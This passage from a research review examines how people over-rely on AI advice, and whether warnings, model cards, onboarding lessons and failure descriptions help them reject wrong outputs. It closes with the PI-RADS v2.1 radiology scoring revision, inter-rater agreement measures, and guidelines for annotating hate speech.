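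The evidence that the warning helped is stronger when Experiments 2 and 3 are combined, since they used the same warning on the same task. Weighting each by its precision gives a reduction in errors of roughly 9 points while the AI was giving advice and 12 points afterwards, with a margin of 6 or 7 points either way. On this rough calculation, the warning probably had some effect in both phases, and its effect in the assisted phase was probably smaller than Experiment 2's estimate but larger than Experiment 3's.

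If a warning does reduce carry-over more than it reduces following, the reason is unclear. People may go along with a label to save effort or avoid conflict with the system without adopting the rule that the label implies. A warning might make it easier for them to drop the AI's answer once it is off the screen. This is a guess, and the experiments did not measure anything that could confirm it.

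The results for the 50/50 images, which have no right answer, are less encouraging. People who had learned the AI's bias might apply it to these images too, and the experiments don't show that a warning prevents this. In Experiment 1, the uninformed group gave the answer that matched the AI's bias 54% of the time, compared with 45% and 46% in the informed groups. In Experiment 2, the figures were 66% without the warning and 59% with it. Neither difference was significant. In Experiment 3, people who had worked with the AI leaned towards its answer more than people who hadn't.

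Carry-over also occurs outside this diagnostic task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot found that people's own judgements became more biased as they repeatedly used a biased AI, in tasks such as judging motion and emotion. Participants also underestimated how much the AI had influenced them.

Warnings made no difference in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position even when they were warned about its bias before or after writing. A participant who doubts a tissue label can go back to the picture and apply the majority rule, but there is no comparable way to check an opinion. People who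 have just written in favour of something may not be able to tell which part of their view came from the software.

### More checking without better choices

A warning matters most if it stops people following wrong advice, and it could do this by making them look at more evidence. Kupfer and colleagues measured both in *Check the box!* (2023). They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as human resources staff and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

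The researchers tried three changes. One group read how the AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A second group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to justify their choices. A control group read only how the dashboard worked. Separately, half of the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw ratings for education, abilities and personality.

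| Change | Effect on checking | Effect on the number of suitable applicants chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about errors | More on a few measures | None detected |
| Reminder of responsibility | None detected | None detected |
| Separate ratings in place of one score | More time on the first page only | None detected |

For the first job, people who had read about errors opened an average of 15.2 detailed applicant pages, against 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, they spent more time on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The warned group did significantly more checking in four of the 18 comparisons of time, clicks and pages beyond the first screen. Kupfer and colleagues describe a tendency towards more checking on all the measures, but their table shows that the warned group spent less time than the control group on individual applicants' overview pages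 in both tasks (121 seconds against 234 in the first), although the difference was not significant.

The extra checking did not lead to better choices. The warned group picked 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job, and the control group picked 4.10 and 4.46. In the second task, this may be because the extra effort went into the chatbot transcripts, which did not contain the dashboard's errors. Participants also did well in every group, which left little room for improvement. Those who opened more applicant pages tended to choose better, but they may just have been more careful.

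Those who had read about errors nonetheless rated their own decisions higher than the control group did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). This may partly reflect their additional checking rather than false confidence, because two of the four rating questions asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. An organisation that asked its staff whether a warning had improved their decisions could easily mistake more checking for better decisions.

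The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible, so they had read and understood it, but it changed neither their checking nor their choices. This conflicts with the older flight-simulation result that responsibility for accuracy reduced automation bias, though a paragraph about data protection law is a weak substitute for being answerable to someone. Participants in a laboratory may also expect the experimenter to evaluate them whatever they read.

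### From coloured cells to clinical work

None of these participants were practising clinicians, and their task was counting colours, not diagnosis. But they resembled expert practitioners more than operators in one respect, as after 12 practice images they could make the judgement reliably without the AI and were better at it than the AI. This makes the result more troubling for professionals, because people followed wrong labels on a question they could answer at a glance.

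Medical students did no better on the same kind of task in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), which tested 86 of them. Students using the AI misclassified 35% of the images on which it was wrong, compared with 1% in a group without it. After the AI was turned off, the error rates were 26% and 1%. The students were in their first and third years, and the task used nothing they had learned in medical school, so the result shows only that being a medical student offers little protection against the AI's errors. The students read no warning, so the experiment does not show whether one would have helped.

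*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam and colleagues, 2022) reports a more realistic comparison, in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Both groups made unbiased decisions on their own. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups, including the clinicians, chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the AI only flagged features of the case and made no recommendation.

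The finding that warnings did not make people reject correct labels is probably the least transferable. A suspicious participant in Vicente and Matute's task could check which colour dominated the image and keep the correct labels. A radiologist with an ambiguous scan can't always resolve her doubt by looking again, so a general warning may lead her to discard correct labels as well as wrong ones.

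Something like this may happen with arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which was instructed to remain truthful and argue for the mainstream view among economists. All of them initially disagreed with that view. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and ChatGPT was less persuasive with them. If the economists were right, the warning made these people less willing to accept good advice.

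Clinicians also face consequences that the participants did not. Physicians typically treat a missed disease differently from a false alarm, and Vicente and Matute expected people to be warier of an AI that missed cases. Participants did follow wrong "positive" labels somewhat more than wrong "negative" ones, but the difference was significant only in Experiment 1. They were paid about £1.30 for 15 minutes and had no real patient to harm, so they had little reason to care which kind of error they made. Clinicians do have a reason to care, and might take a warning more seriously. But a clinician may still be using the tool months after reading the warning, while participants had to remember it for the rest of a session at most.

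Both kinds of text also left out the most useful fact about this AI, that all its errors fell on one mixture. A participant who knew that could have checked the close cases more carefully and accepted the AI's answers on the rest.

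## Descriptions of where a model fails

Model documentation can tell people where an AI makes errors, which the warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments did not do. Three research groups tested ways of providing this information between 2020 and 2023. The AI systems they used are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the experiments still help show how people use descriptions of an AI's weaknesses.

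### What the documents contain

The best-known format is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Until then, developers had mostly compared models by their performance on a whole test set. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, list the nine sections that the proposal asks for:

- basic details, such as the version, the licence and whom to contact
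- intended uses, and similar uses for which the model is unsuitable
- factors that affect performance, such as demographic group, instrument or environment
- the performance measures
- the data used for evaluation
- the data used for training
- results broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors
- ethical considerations
- remaining caveats and recommendations

Someone who checks individual outputs would probably find the results broken down by category most useful, but may not find them. Bhat and colleagues compared public model cards with the original proposal and concluded that most development teams had adopted the name without providing meaningful and comprehensive documentation. Explanations of the evaluation statistics were among the weakest parts of the cards.

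*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for front-line clinicians, meant to make clear when they should and should not use a model's output in a decision. The paper argues for the label but reports no experiment on its effects.

### What an average leaves out

Knowing that a model is right 78% of the time can help a reader decide whether to use it, but not which answers to check. The accuracy figures in Vicente and Matute's first experiment had the same limitation.

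The 78% comes from a card in Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their AI looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car, and the card also broke its accuracy down:

| Type of image | AI accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
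| No cars | 83% |
| Daytime or overcast | 75% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |

This breakdown is hard to use because the largest differences in accuracy depend on how many traffic lights are in the image, and a person who knew that number wouldn't need the AI. Accuracy barely changes with properties that a person can see more easily, such as daylight.

The person can also see the AI's answer, and the card indirectly indicates how far to trust it. About half of the images in this dataset contained a traffic light. In 100 images with that split, an AI with 78% accuracy overall and 86% on images without lights would report a light 42 times and be right 35 times (83%). It would report no light 58 times and be right 43 times (74%). The person should therefore be more suspicious when the AI finds no light, but few people would work this out from the card.

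### From errors to lessons

Mozannar and colleagues wanted to produce more usable descriptions automatically and teach them to people before they started work. Their method looks for groups of similar cases, called regions, in which people should change how they use the AI, so it needs data on people as well as on the AI. In the traffic-light task, 25 participants answered first without the AI and then with it. The researchers collected their answers and their decisions about using the AI for 400 images, then trained a statistical model on this data to predict what people would do on the remaining images.

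The next step places every image in a mathematical space where similar images lie close together. The researchers used CLIP, a model that puts images and text in the same space, so that a region of similar images should also be possible to describe in words. A region has a centre *c*, a radius *γ* and a set of weights *w* that determine how much each dimension counts. An image at position *e* for which the AI gave the answer *a* belongs to the region if

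‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ,

where ∘ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each region also gets a rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI".

To choose between possible regions, the method calculates how much people would gain from the rule. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the gain in a region N is

G(N) = Σ (loss under people's present habits − loss under the rule),

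summed over the images in N. This is the number of errors that the rule would prevent. In an invented example, people rely on their own eyes for 100 night-time images and get 30 wrong, while the AI gets 12 wrong. The rule "use the AI" would then gain 18. If people already used the AI's answer on all of those images, the gain would be zero and the method would have no reason to teach the region, however good the AI was there. A model card would list the same accuracy in both situations.

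The algorithm adds one region at a time. It adjusts the centre, radius and weights to increase the gain, with penalties for regions that are too small, too large or too mixed. In one test of the method, each region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the data, and the same rule had to be best for at least 80% of the images in it.

A language model then describes the region. It receives captions of 15 images from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a summary that should distinguish the two groups. The algorithm then finds the outside image that best fits the summary and the inside image that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and prompts the model again. For one region of empty highways at night, the first summary didn't mention that the highways were empty, because captions mentioned cars when they were present but not when they were absent. After the algorithm found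 a busy city street as a counterexample, the summary specified an uncongested highway.

The onboarding starts with practice and the model card, followed by one lesson per region. In each lesson, the participant answers an example with the AI's advice and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, the rule, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of other examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

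### Traffic lights

The traffic-light experiment had four groups of 50 people recruited online. The first group worked both with and without the AI. The second went through the onboarding and then worked both with and without on-screen recommendations, which repeated the relevant rule and description next to the AI's answer. The third saw the recommendations but had no onboarding. The fourth went through a comparison onboarding based on regions from an existing error-finding method. They answered examples and received feedback but never saw a description or rule. Every participant had read the model card.

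| Condition | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| Onboarding | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |
| Comparison onboarding | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |

People who had the onboarding were right 5.4 percentage points more often than people who used the AI without it (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They also did better than the AI alone. No other condition differed significantly from working with the AI without onboarding.

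The data don't establish that the onboarding in Mozannar and colleagues' study did more than familiarise people with the task. The researchers take the comparison onboarding's weaker result as a sign that it did, but the two differed by only 2.2 points, about one standard error. The comparison group was 3.2 points more accurate than people without onboarding, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain. Oddly, the same onboarded people did worse when the screen reminded them of the rules. Averaging their scores with and without the reminder would reduce the gain to about 4 points.

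The wording of the lessons is another reason to doubt that the descriptions were what helped participants. The study used an earlier prompt for the language model, which the researchers say performed slightly worse, and many of the resulting descriptions could fit almost any photograph taken from a car. One region was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". Participants may have learned more from the examples, the feedback and the accuracy figures than from descriptions like this.

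The results also don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. The share of people pressing the button doesn't show how often they accepted the AI's answer, because they were supposed to press it only if the AI had helped them, not if they had reached the same answer alone. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was right 79% of the time, a gain of 5.4 points could mean that acceptance of wrong answers fell by 26 points, that acceptance of right answers rose by 7 points, or some mixture. An organisation trying to prevent over-reliance would need to know which of these happened.

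### Multiple-choice questions

The second task used multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects from the MMLU collection. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation for each question. The researchers deliberately included subjects in which the model was unusually strong or weak, and the onboarding taught seven regions. They did not include a comparison onboarding for budget reasons.

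| Condition | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9% | – | – |
| Person alone | 52.8% | – | 30.6 |
| Person with AI | 75.0% | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| Onboarding | 74.4% | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 73.7% | 34.5% | 22.9 |
| Recommendations only | 69.8% | 34.2% | 29.5 |

Onboarding had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy was about 5 points lower when people received recommendations without onboarding, a difference the researchers call weakly significant, although the corrected p-value was 0.10. These people also took about 6 seconds longer per question.

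Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the tasks. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people on the questions but about equal to them on traffic lights. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't determine the answer, so people already had a warning to be careful in those cases. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the gap in ability or the explanations.

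The size of the gap between human and AI accuracy probably matters, because advice to ignore the AI helps only people who can do better without it. The method is meant to account for this by comparing human and AI accuracy within each region, but where people are much less accurate overall, there are likely to be fewer regions where ignoring the AI helps.

The descriptions were much clearer here than in the traffic-light task. They included "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience" and questions involving calculation, both easy to recognise. Yet they brought no gain, whereas the traffic-light onboarding worked despite its vague descriptions. A good description of a region may be necessary for this kind of guidance to work, but it evidently isn't sufficient.

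### Descriptions attached to the doubtful cases

A reader of a model card has to remember the failures it describes and notice when a case matches one. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, removed both steps by showing a description of the failure next to the AI's answer on exactly the cases it applied to. A typical description was that the model was 20% accurate for this type of case, or that it confused two categories 80% of the time.

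The researchers recruited 225 crowdworkers and divided them among three tasks. Within each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answers and one saw the answers with descriptions. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. They told everyone who used it that it was 90% accurate, but it was 73% accurate on the 30 items. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one problem group and one of five in another.

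| Task | Problem group where the AI was 40% accurate | Problem group where the AI was 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Real or fake hotel review | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite image, ten categories | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Bird photograph, ten species | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

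People given the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone on the hotel review and bird tasks, but people given only the AI were not. The two groups with the AI did not differ significantly in overall accuracy on any task. The paper's claim that descriptions significantly improve decisions therefore depends on a comparison with people who had no AI. Each group had at most 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the descriptions.

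The descriptions made a detectable difference in only one of the six problem groups, the woodpeckers. People could tell the woodpeckers apart without help, did worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers, and recovered when they also read that the AI confused them. On satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time and seem to have spotted the AI's errors without a description. The woodpecker result fits the idea that a description of failures is most useful to a person who has the skill to do the task but would otherwise defer to the AI.

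On the hotel reviews, Cabrera and colleagues think that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. With only two options, choosing the opposite of an AI that is right 20% of the time would be right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on all ordinary reviews and reversed it on all the problem reviews would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants with descriptions scored below the 73% that the AI achieved alone. They may not have believed the figures, or may have been reluctant to call a review fake because of a percentage. Guidance for such readers might work better if it included an explicit instruction, such as "choose the other answer unless you have a strong reason not to".

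The researchers had not expected descriptions to make people rely more on the AI elsewhere. On ordinary hotel reviews, people with the AI alone beat unaided people by about 14 points, and those who also had descriptions beat them by about 21. On ordinary satellite images, the gains were about 5 and 6 points. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups. This would resemble the spacecraft experiments, in which people distrusted the function that had failed but not the whole aid. However, the paper reports no significant difference on ordinary items between the groups with and without descriptions, and their trust ratings didn't differ either.

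If the effect is real, it may matter more in practice than the corrected failures. Problem cases made up a third of the experiment, but they could make up only about 8% of all cases if the AI were 90% accurate overall, as participants had read. At that share, keeping people from rejecting good advice on the other 92% would matter more than it did in the experiment, and correcting the problem cases would matter less.

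### Learning the model's patterns

A different approach is to teach people what the model has learned about the task so that they can judge better themselves. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, using the same collection of hotel reviews. A simple statistical model could distinguish fake reviews from real ones with 86% accuracy. It had learned patterns that people tend to miss. For example, writers who had only imagined their stay often mentioned "Chicago" where a real guest would name a more specific place.

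Some participants read guidelines that the researchers had drawn from published papers on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, fake reviews use more superlatives and emotional words and focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while real ones give more concrete details of rooms and locations. Other participants worked through ten examples. They guessed whether each review was real, then saw the correct answer, the model's answer and the ten most important words, with those suggesting a fake in red and those suggesting a real review in green. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the examples, including one that repeated important words at intervals. They also tested that method in combination with the guidelines.

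In the first experiment, 480 crowdworkers judged 20 new reviews without help from the model. Accuracy reached only about 60% after training. All five kinds of training led to higher scores than no training, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and randomly chosen examples. No kind of training did significantly better than another.

Interviews with 16 engineering students before the experiments suggest why the training had so little effect. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered and applied a couple of them, but students complained that there were too many to memorise and wanted to consult them during the task. All 12 who had seen selected examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake, and seven of them simply memorised words or matched patterns.

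The second experiment, with another 480 people, gave everyone the guidelines and examples and then varied the help during the task:

| Help while judging reviews | Result |
|---|---|
| None | About 60% correct |
| Important words highlighted in one colour | No significant improvement |
| Important words in red and green | About 70% correct |
| Red and green words plus the model's answer, with or without the guidelines and a statement of its accuracy | No significant improvement over red and green words alone |

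The colours helped because they showed whether each word suggested a genuine or a fake review. They also came close to revealing the model's answer, since the model had probably classified a review full of red words as fake. The rise from 60% to 70% therefore may not mean that people got better at applying what they had learned. Most still did worse than they would have by accepting the model's answers. Of the 320 people who saw coloured words, 26 were more accurate than the model on their 20 reviews, compared with two of the 480 people in the first experiment.

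Everyone in the second experiment had received training, so it can't show whether training adds anything to the help people get during the task. In the third experiment, everyone saw highlighted words but only some people were trained, and training improved accuracy. People also did better with explanations from the simple model than with those from BERT, a more accurate but more complex language model. Explanations from a more accurate model can evidently be less useful for training people, at least when they consist of highlighted words.

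Model cards describe a model's behaviour, whereas Lai and colleagues' guidelines are closer to a classification rule. The results of Lai and colleagues suggest that such material helps more when people can use it while deciding than when they must recall it. But the on-screen recommendations in the traffic-light and multiple-choice tasks did not significantly help.

### Ratings of the documents

None of these experiments tested the model card itself. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, every participant with access to the AI had read one, including those without onboarding. The researchers think the card may have improved the performance of the groups without onboarding, but testing this would have required a group without the card. The card drew on earlier research that asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI before using it, but the information clinicians ask for may not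 improve their decisions.

Research on documentation quality often asks only whether people think a document is good. In *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) asked 35 people who build AI models to rate parts of existing documents, including sections on the conditions in which a model performs poorly. They rated nine qualities, such as completeness, clarity and choice of vocabulary. In a second study, 19 model builders wrote sections for an imagined newcomer called Carmen. She had six months of experience in data science and knew several kinds of statistical model, so she is a poor stand-in for a nurse or a benefits officer. Ratings from model builders can help identify a confusing paragraph, but they can't show whether anyone would reject more wrong outputs after reading it.

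A more recent comparison, *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), included members of the public as well as developers and compliance experts. Participants read about the risks and benefits of an AI system on either a card or a longer report, then decided whether to recommend or reject the system. The card did better on all the quantitative measures, and its usability advantage was especially clear among members of the public, but some participants found it too simple for complex decisions. The study provides evidence about how to present information to people deciding whether to adopt a system. It doesn't show whether people already using the system would know which outputs to doubt, or whether either document was better than none.

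Usability and perceived usefulness are also poor evidence of better judgement. In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, 90% of the people who received both guidelines and selected examples called the training useful, more than in any other group, but they were not significantly more accurate than people with no training. People who studied randomly chosen examples rated their training significantly lower, yet they were significantly more accurate than the untrained group.

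## Rewritten classification rules for prostate scans and online text

Radiologists use a shared set of classification rules, the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS), to read prostate MRI scans with or without an AI. They score a suspicious area, or lesion, from 1 (significant cancer is highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). Biopsies can later show which lesions contained cancer, so researchers can test whether a new edition of the rules made radiologists more accurate as well as more consistent.

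Radiologists using version 2 of PI-RADS often disagreed, and the PI-RADS steering committee issued version 2.1 in 2019. Turkbey, Rosenkrantz and colleagues (2019), in *Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System Version 2.1*, expected the changes to reduce variation between readers and simplify scoring. Version 2.1 is still the international standard, according to Ponsiglione, Schoots and Padhani (2026), in *The evolving PI-RADS paradigm*.

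### What version 2.1 changed

In a prostate MRI examination, diffusion images show how freely water moves through the tissue, T2-weighted images show its structure, and contrast images show how quickly an injected agent reaches it. The radiologist scores each kind of image, and fixed rules combine the scores. The diffusion score counts most in the outer part of the gland (the peripheral zone), and the T2-weighted score counts most in the inner part (the transition zone).

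Version 2.1 rewrote two of the five diffusion scores. Radiologists look at two diffusion images, a map on which suspicious tissue is dark and a second image on which it is bright. The European Society of Urogenital Radiology's *Revisions in PI-RADS v2.1* sets the old and new definitions side by side. In simplified form:

| Diffusion score | Version 2 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Indistinct dark area on the map | Line-shaped or wedge-shaped area, dark on the map or bright on the other image |
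| 3 | Distinct spot, mildly or moderately dark on the map and at most mildly bright on the other image | Distinct spot that differs from its background; may be markedly abnormal on one image but not both |
| 4 | Distinct spot under 1.5 cm, markedly abnormal on both images | Unchanged |

The new wording replaced a judgement about how dark a spot was with one about its shape. It also covered spots that were markedly dark on the map but only mildly bright on the other image, which had previously fitted neither score 3 nor score 4.

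Older men often have harmless nodules in the transition zone. PI-RADS version 2.1 lowered the T2-weighted score of a round, completely encapsulated nodule from 2 to 1. A mostly encapsulated nodule, or a uniform one without a capsule, became an "atypical nodule" with a score of 2, and a diffusion score of 4 or 5 now raised its overall score to 3. *Detection rates for prostate cancer using PI-RADS 2.1 upgrading rules* explains that "markedly" abnormal means more abnormal than anything else in the same zone. The committee also clarified when a contrast image counts as negative.

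### Correcting agreement for chance

Two radiologists who scored scans by tossing coins would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each had assigned the same mix of labels at random. Suppose two radiologists each call half of the scans suspicious. By chance, both would say "suspicious" on 25% of scans and "not suspicious" on another 25%, so pₑ is 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, or 60% of the possible improvement over chance. For ordered scores such as PI-RADS, researchers often use a weighted version, which treats a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

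The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If both radiologists call 90% of scans suspicious, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 80% agreement gives a κ slightly below zero. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) report a real case in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using a related measure, Krippendorff's α. Their three coders agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues and 72% of the time on whether it concerned gun control. But α was lower for commercial issues (0.37) than for gun control (0.41), because very few texts concerned commercial issues.

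### The same radiologists with both versions

In *Characterization of high-grade prostate cancer at multiparametric MRI*, Di Franco, Souchon and colleagues (2023) asked 21 radiologists from nine hospitals to score the same 240 lesions under both versions. Seven were seniors with more than five years of experience, seven were seniors with less, and seven were juniors. They knew where each lesion was but not what the biopsy had found. Eighty of the lesions contained significant cancer.

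Two further measures compare the scores with the biopsies. Sensitivity is the share of significant cancers that a radiologist flags, and specificity is the share of other lesions that they leave unflagged. In the table, a score of 3 or more counts as a flag. The first figure in each cell is for version 2 and the second is for version 2.1.

| Readers | Weighted κ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
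| Experienced seniors | 0.45 → 0.47 | 94% → 93% | 24% → 33% |
| Less experienced seniors | 0.45 → 0.43 | 98% → 98% | 11% → 13% |
| Juniors | 0.44 → 0.39 | 97% → 94% | 12% → 19% |

The revision did not improve agreement and may have reduced it among juniors, although the confidence intervals overlap. Specificity rose a little in every group, but these estimates are also uncertain. The typical reader gave 17 lesions a lower score under version 2.1, including two significant cancers. A third of all the lesions were significant cancers, so 17 chosen at random would have included about six. The new wording therefore did separate cancers from other lesions to some extent. The typical reader also raised the scores of four lesions, one of them a significant cancer.

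One lesion shows how the rewrite could work. It was a 13-millimetre line in the peripheral zone, and the biopsy found normal tissue with mild inflammation nearby. Under version 2, fifteen of the 21 radiologists gave it a diffusion score of 3. Under version 2.1, which mentions lines explicitly, fifteen gave it a 2. The overall scores changed as follows:

| Overall score | Radiologists using version 2 | Radiologists using version 2.1 |
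|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 |

The share of all possible pairs of radiologists who agreed rose from 48% to 60%. More importantly, most radiologists moved from "likely" to "unlikely" on a lesion that was not cancer. A score of 4 allows for some harmless lesions, so one biopsy can't prove it wrong, but the lower score was clearly more useful to this patient.

Such cases were too few to raise agreement overall. Some of the remaining disagreement arose before the radiologists applied the new definitions. All 21 placed a lesion in the same zone in only 142 of the 240 cases, and the zone determines which score counts most. Di Franco and colleagues also point to words that remain subjective, such as "marked", "focal" and "mostly encapsulated". Two radiologists who know the definition of "marked" can still disagree about how dark an area looks.

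The radiologists applied both versions in a single session, which may have hidden part of the difference between them. The researchers defend this choice by saying that most of the radiologists already knew version 2 and could not have forgotten it, and that a second session would have added fatigue to a task that took 15 to 20 hours. The single session also meant that the radiologists got no extra practice between the two sets of scores, so practice can't explain the small gain in specificity.

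Experience made more difference than the version of the rules. With version 2.1, experienced seniors had an 80% chance of scoring a random significant cancer above a random other lesion (counting ties as half), compared with 74% for each of the other two groups. Experienced seniors did better mainly because they gave lower scores to lesions that were not significant cancers.

### What the meta-analyses found

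Three meta-analyses pooled studies that directly compared the two versions. *Inter-reader agreement of the prostate imaging reporting and data system version v2.1* (Wen, Ji and colleagues, 2022) examined agreement between readers. *Performance of Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System Version 2.1* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2021) and *Comparison of diagnostic performance and inter-reader agreement* (Lee, Vellayappan and Tan, 2022) examined accuracy.

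| Meta-analysis | Studies comparing both versions | Measure | Version 2 | Version 2.1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 7 | κ, whole gland | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Wen and colleagues | 6 | κ, transition zone | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Park and colleagues | 5 | Specificity | 61% | 76% | 0.37 |
| Lee and colleagues | 8 | Specificity | 66% | 62% | 0.02 |

Neither of the last two studies found a significant change in sensitivity. The analysis of agreement can't rule out a modest improvement, but in Hötker, Blüthgen and colleagues (2020), *Comparison of the PI-RADS 2.1 scoring system to PI-RADS 2.0*, agreement between the two readers was lower under version 2.1 (κ = 0.51) than under version 2 (κ = 0.57).

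The results on specificity conflict, and differences between prostate zones may partly explain why. The radiologists in Di Franco and colleagues' study placed about 204 of the 240 lesions in the peripheral zone and only 26 in the transition zone, so the study mostly tested the new diffusion wording. For the transition zone, version 2.1 also added a rule that can only raise scores, and Lee and colleagues found that specificity there fell from 72% to 67%. RSNA's *Upgraded PI-RADS 3 Prostate Lesions* reports that lesions raised to a score of 3 are less likely to be significant cancer, and that the rule may therefore cause unnecessary biopsies. Version 2.1 could thus have reduced false alarms in the peripheral zone while increasing them in the transition zone.

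Another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance of MRI in detecting prostate cancer*, found higher sensitivity with version 2.1 (88%) than with version 2 (81%). However, it compared five studies that used version 2.1 with six that used version 2, so differences in patients, scanners or radiologists could explain the result.

Little evidence suggests that the new edition helped readers at one level of experience more than another. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between versions among readers with less than five years of experience or among those with more. Of the factors Wen and colleagues examined, only reader experience distinguished studies with high agreement under version 2.1. Agreement averaged 0.76 in studies whose readers were all experienced and 0.56 in studies with mixed groups.

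### Agreement without accuracy

If two radiologists give yes-or-no answers and agree on 68% of scans, one of them must be wrong on each of the other 32%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 84%. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, because both can be wrong about the same scan.

In an invented example, two radiologists judge 100 lesions, half of which are cancers. Each correctly classifies 80% of the cancers and 80% of the benign lesions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 68 lesions (both right on 64 and both wrong on 4), and κ is 0.36. They then adopt a new rule so clear that they always apply it identically, but it misclassifies one type of lesion that makes up 30 of the 100. They now agree on every lesion, so κ is 1 and a hospital that measured only agreement would judge the rule a success, even though accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%.

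*An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* reports a milder case. Its three radiologists reached a κ of about 0.75, well above the figures in Di Franco and colleagues' study. They missed almost no significant cancers, but their specificity was only 20%, 30% and 46%. They gave most patients a score of 4 or 5, and they agreed on many false alarms. A radiologist who worries mostly about missed cancers might accept those false alarms, but the κ alone doesn't show them.

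### Hate speech under three sets of instructions

Biopsies provide an outside check on the rule for classifying prostate lesions. No such check exists for whether a post is hateful, and an organisation first has to decide whose standard raters should apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive guidelines. Descriptive guidelines invite raters to give their own views, so the labels work like a survey. Prescriptive guidelines ask raters to set their views aside and apply one written standard, such as a social media company's content policy.

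How to interpret disagreement between raters, and therefore a low κ, depends on the aim of the guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that a rater misapplied the rules or that the rules are inadequate, and someone should find out which. Under descriptive guidelines, it may be the information the organisation wanted or it may be the result of carelessness, and the labels alone don't show which.

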